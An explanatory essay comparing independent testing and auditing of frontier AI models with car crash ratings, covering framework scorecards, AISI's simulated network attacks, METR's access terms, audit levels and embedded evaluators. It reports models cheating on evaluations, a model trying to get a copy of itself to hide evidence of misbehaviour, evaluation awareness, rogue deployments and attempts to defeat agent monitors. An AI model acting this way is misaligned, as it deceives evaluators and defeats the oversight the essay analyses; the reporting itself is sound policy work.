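Critics object that a scorecard based on documents rewards companies for writing well. A careful developer that publishes little may score below a careless one with a good policy department. At xAI, for example, practice differed from the written policy. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised to share test results and set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, and the model exceeded the draft's limits in cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted those limits.

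SaferAI lowered xAI's scores because the company's final framework often had "may" where the draft had "would". It did not count the missing report for Grok 4, because it scored only what the framework promised. It also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company can earn points for hiring an outside auditor even if the auditor is incompetent.

Stelling and colleagues accept these limits but reply that they chose practices a company ought to document publicly anyway. If a framework scores badly, either the company's plans are inadequate or outsiders can't tell what they are, and both are worth knowing. They have also published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that anyone can challenge them.

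The Future of Life Institute grades conduct as well as written policies. Its experts found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. To judge conduct, they rely on lawsuits, journalism and other reports of past behaviour, which may be scarce for a company that attracts little attention. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for governance, although some experts found little to evaluate at these companies and others noted that there were no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation.

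Documents are a particularly poor basis for comparing companies from different legal systems. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary promises, partly because they follow binding rules and official standards. Breaking the rules can lead to heavy fines or the loss of a licence. The institute gives its experts a summary of these rules for each domain and lets them decide whether a Chinese law deserves more or less credit than an American company's promise.

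There is also a case for vague wording, because nobody knows yet which precautions will work for more capable models. A company that commits to the wrong one may follow it too long or distort its risk assessments to avoid triggering it. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic made a similar argument when the company gave up its unconditional promise to pause. SaferAI's researchers grant that flexibility is reasonable if a framework is mainly meant to help a company learn, but they object that regulators and the public can't hold a company to vague wording.

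California law may make this conflict worse, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. SaferAI gives more points for firm promises, but a cautious lawyer would now advise against them, since it is hard for a company to violate a statement about what it "may" do. Stelling and colleagues see independent audits as a way around this, because auditors could check what a company does even if it has promised little in public. They already give credit for such audits in some of their criteria.

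## Independent testing of frontier AI models compared with car testing

The independent audits that SaferAI's researchers hope for are still rare, but several outside organisations already test AI models or examine developers' safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, simulates cyberattacks and studies how far models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, measures what models can do without human help and studies how developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

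The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, describes three uses for outside assessors. First, they can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from the results. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Second, they can test a model with their own methods. Third, they can lend the developer expertise and staff. An organisation that lends staff works much like a contractor, and the forum says such work is less about judging safety claims. Car-rating programmes don't offer manufacturers this kind of help.

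### A simulated attack in 32 steps

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI tested how well the model could break into computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find something hidden in a target system by exploiting a weakness. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at that level.

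Each of these challenges tests a single skill, while a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it try ten times, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

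Mythos Preview took over the whole network three times and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Counting steps gives partial credit, as Euro NCAP does for a car that slows down before it hits the target. This lets AISI see how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

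AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least three successes in about one in four comparisons. Results on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial control systems, are better evidence of an improvement. The earlier version never got through it, and the newer one did in three of ten attempts.

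### What evaluators may see and publish

Released models refuse many dangerous requests, which hides what they could do for someone who gets around the refusals. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI therefore asks developers for a version trained only to be helpful. It also wants to be able to switch off the safeguards and train the model further on particular tasks. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, but a release is often imminent when testing starts, so AISI designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives.

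Evaluators often get less than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many have limited access and information, and little time.

OpenAI gave METR fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including a version without the usual guardrails and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating:

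| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because other test scores supplied by OpenAI showed no abilities far beyond those of existing models.

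OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. METR understood that the company would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But they could redact their own information,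 and until they had approved some of it for publication, they could leave the project without any announcement.

METR says that it needs good relations with the companies and that this influenced the report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Car-rating programmes exist to make such comparisons, and Euro NCAP could publish them against the manufacturers' will because it could buy the cars. METR can't buy a model that a company uses only internally.

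METR has less trouble getting money than getting access to models. Developers give it access and tokens, but it accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors cover most of its costs, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outsiders much deeper access. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its models from theft and how it makes safety decisions.

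The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The best current assessments reach this level, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole.

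The two higher levels aren't feasible yet, technically or organisationally. At those levels, auditors would rely on even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

An audit's AAL does not indicate how safe the company is. Auditors could find terrible security in an AAL-2 audit, or find nothing wrong in an AAL-1 audit because they saw too little. Car buyers rarely need to distinguish the level of a test from its result, because the rating programme measures the crash itself. Outsiders would usually read only a summary or redacted report of an AI audit and have to trust the auditor for the rest, as investors do with a company's accounts.

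Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would accredit and supervise the auditors. Audit findings would expire automatically when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a major update. Euro NCAP instead asks the manufacturer once a year whether anything has changed.

Audits cost money, so careful companies could be at a disadvantage if their competitors refused to take part. The proposal acknowledges that auditors also need a standard to audit against. Some of its many authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea.

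### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have come closest to developing shared protocols. According to AISI (2026), they have worked together since 2024 in a network that now has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States. The network has published a best-practice document and three joint tests.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Part of a second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

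*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third exercise. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. In the fraud and leak tests, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and had two other models judge their behaviour. People then assessed it themselves, but they could see the judging models' verdicts, which may have influenced them. The institutes cared more about problems with the method than about the scores, because testing agents was so new.

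Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part in the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines every institute's role in the three exercises, found no later exercise.

These exercises resemble the working groups that designed emergency braking tests before any programme used them in ratings. Car programmes then spread their methods largely by publishing protocols that others could copy. AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. But evaluators have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since developers could train a model on published tasks and some tasks contain information that would help an attacker. Institutes therefore have to share the most important material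 privately, which will make informal harmonization slower for AI than for cars.

### The parts compared

| Part | Car ratings | Independent testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the product | Programmes can buy cars from dealers | Anyone can pay to use many released models, but the developer decides who sees unreleased ones or versions without safeguards |
| Common instrument | Standard dummies and soft targets | None agreed |
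| Link to real injuries | Crash records | A few investigated incidents |
| Stable product | The structure lasts for years, while software can change | The developer can update the model at any time |
| Audience that acts | Buyers, and manufacturers that want to attract them | Mainly the developer |
| A bar that rises | Higher thresholds and new tests | Harder tasks, but no agreed pass mark |

AI evaluators have no shared instrument like the crash-test dummy. The Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. Even a small change in a question's wording can alter a model's answers.

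No one has a curve that converts "22 of 32 steps" into the probability of a successful attack on a real company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to learn much from such results beyond the specific settings tested. Experiments can close part of the gap. AISI compares people who have an AI model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Such trials resemble the laboratory research behind the injury curves, but they can't replace accident records. Researchers were able to compare star ratings with hundreds of fatal collisions, but waiting for that many AI catastrophes would do too much harm.

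Serious incidents provide some evidence. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. But outsiders can usually investigate an incident only if the developer lets them, whereas researchers studying road accidents can use police reports that manufacturers don't control.

Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Each attempt uncovered several new weaknesses. Working with developers in this way can be faster than publishing a bad rating and waiting for customers to react. But it works only if the company is willing, and the public can't tell how many problems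 the company ignored.

Evaluators also keep making their tests harder. After Mythos Preview took over a simulated network called The Last Ones, AISI planned networks with active defenders. However, a higher score on these tests means a more dangerous model. When Euro NCAP raises a threshold, a manufacturer has to build a safer car to keep its stars, whereas a harder hacking test only lets AISI keep measuring how capable models are. To demand more safety, evaluators would have to set a limit for acceptable risk and test whether the developer's safeguards keep the model's risk below it.

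The early history of car ratings still supports starting with imperfect tests. Euro NCAP published its first results despite known gaps in its tests and objections from manufacturers, and improved the tests later. In its early years, AISI thought the science was too new to certify an AI system as safe. Crash ratings require less certainty than that because they compare cars in the same test rather than certify that a car is safe.

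An evaluator could do the same with released AI models today, without asking permission. It could not test models that companies use only internally, and it could find dangerous abilities only to the extent that it got past the safeguards. But testing the safeguards of every leading model in the same way would give customers a comparison that METR deliberately left out of its report.

AI companies also differ from the carmakers of 1997 in their public attitude toward outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments play a critical role. Disputes over AI testing are mostly about what evaluators may see and publish.

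### Harm to people who bought nothing

A car with a strong cabin protects its buyer and their family. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used the model. The developer's other customers are no worse off, and may dislike the safeguards, which sometimes block harmless requests. A developer therefore loses fewer sales from a bad result on a misuse test than a carmaker does when a cabin collapses in a crash test.

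Car ratings had the same problem with pedestrian protection until Euro NCAP made it a condition for a good overall rating. An AI rating could likewise combine protection against misuse with qualities customers want, such as reliable answers, but this would work only if customers cared about the combined rating.

Governments and insurers have better reasons to care about strangers' losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive uses. American car insurers fund IIHS because they pay for injuries. But some insurers have excluded AI harms from their policies altogether, which leaves them little reason to fund tests of AI models.

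### Models that notice the test

An AI model may detect from the situation that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently without anyone having intended this. A car can do so only if someone designs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they wrote software that recognised diesel emissions tests.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show what METR called "substantial situational awareness". OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

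Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A count of such statements can't show whether the newer model is worse at noticing tests or notices them just as often but mentions it less.

METR sees the same difficulty with misbehaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this let OpenAI detect the cheating. If a future model appeared to behave much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its behaviour. An unusually good crash result doesn't raise this concern, because a car can't learn to deceive its testers.

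Hidden questions and random checks keep a developer from preparing a model for particular tasks, but the model can still recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. They can also look at what the model did in ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test, but they need the developer's internal records to do so. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring.

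### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describe what followed. The terms vary a good deal, even within one company:

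| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic has to approve |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people with office space, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
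| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the access an employee has, but it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. If Anthropic kept to these terms, METR could say publicly that a redaction was unjustified without revealing what the company had removed.

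METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. Goodfire, the fourth evaluator at OpenAI, will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

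Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The projects are short, evaluators can't read internal chat and can speak only to certain employees, and none of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. They know how the company works with outsiders, but they are in dispute with it.

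Independence is a problem at Anthropic too. It named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Carmakers also pay for many Euro NCAP tests, but Euro NCAP decides how to test the car and publishes the result.

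### What is voluntary and what binds

All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the accord that executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed at the White House in late September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. NPR points out that evaluators have no uniform rules to follow and less power than the companies they assess. A company can comply with the accord by choosing an undemanding evaluator.

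The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues criticise the code for not specifying what "appropriate" access means in practice.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of frontier developers from 2028, but there is no common test yet. NHTSA's first ratings, by contrast, used a crash procedure already established in law. Without an agreed technical standard, two auditors in Illinois could reach different conclusions about equally risky companies.
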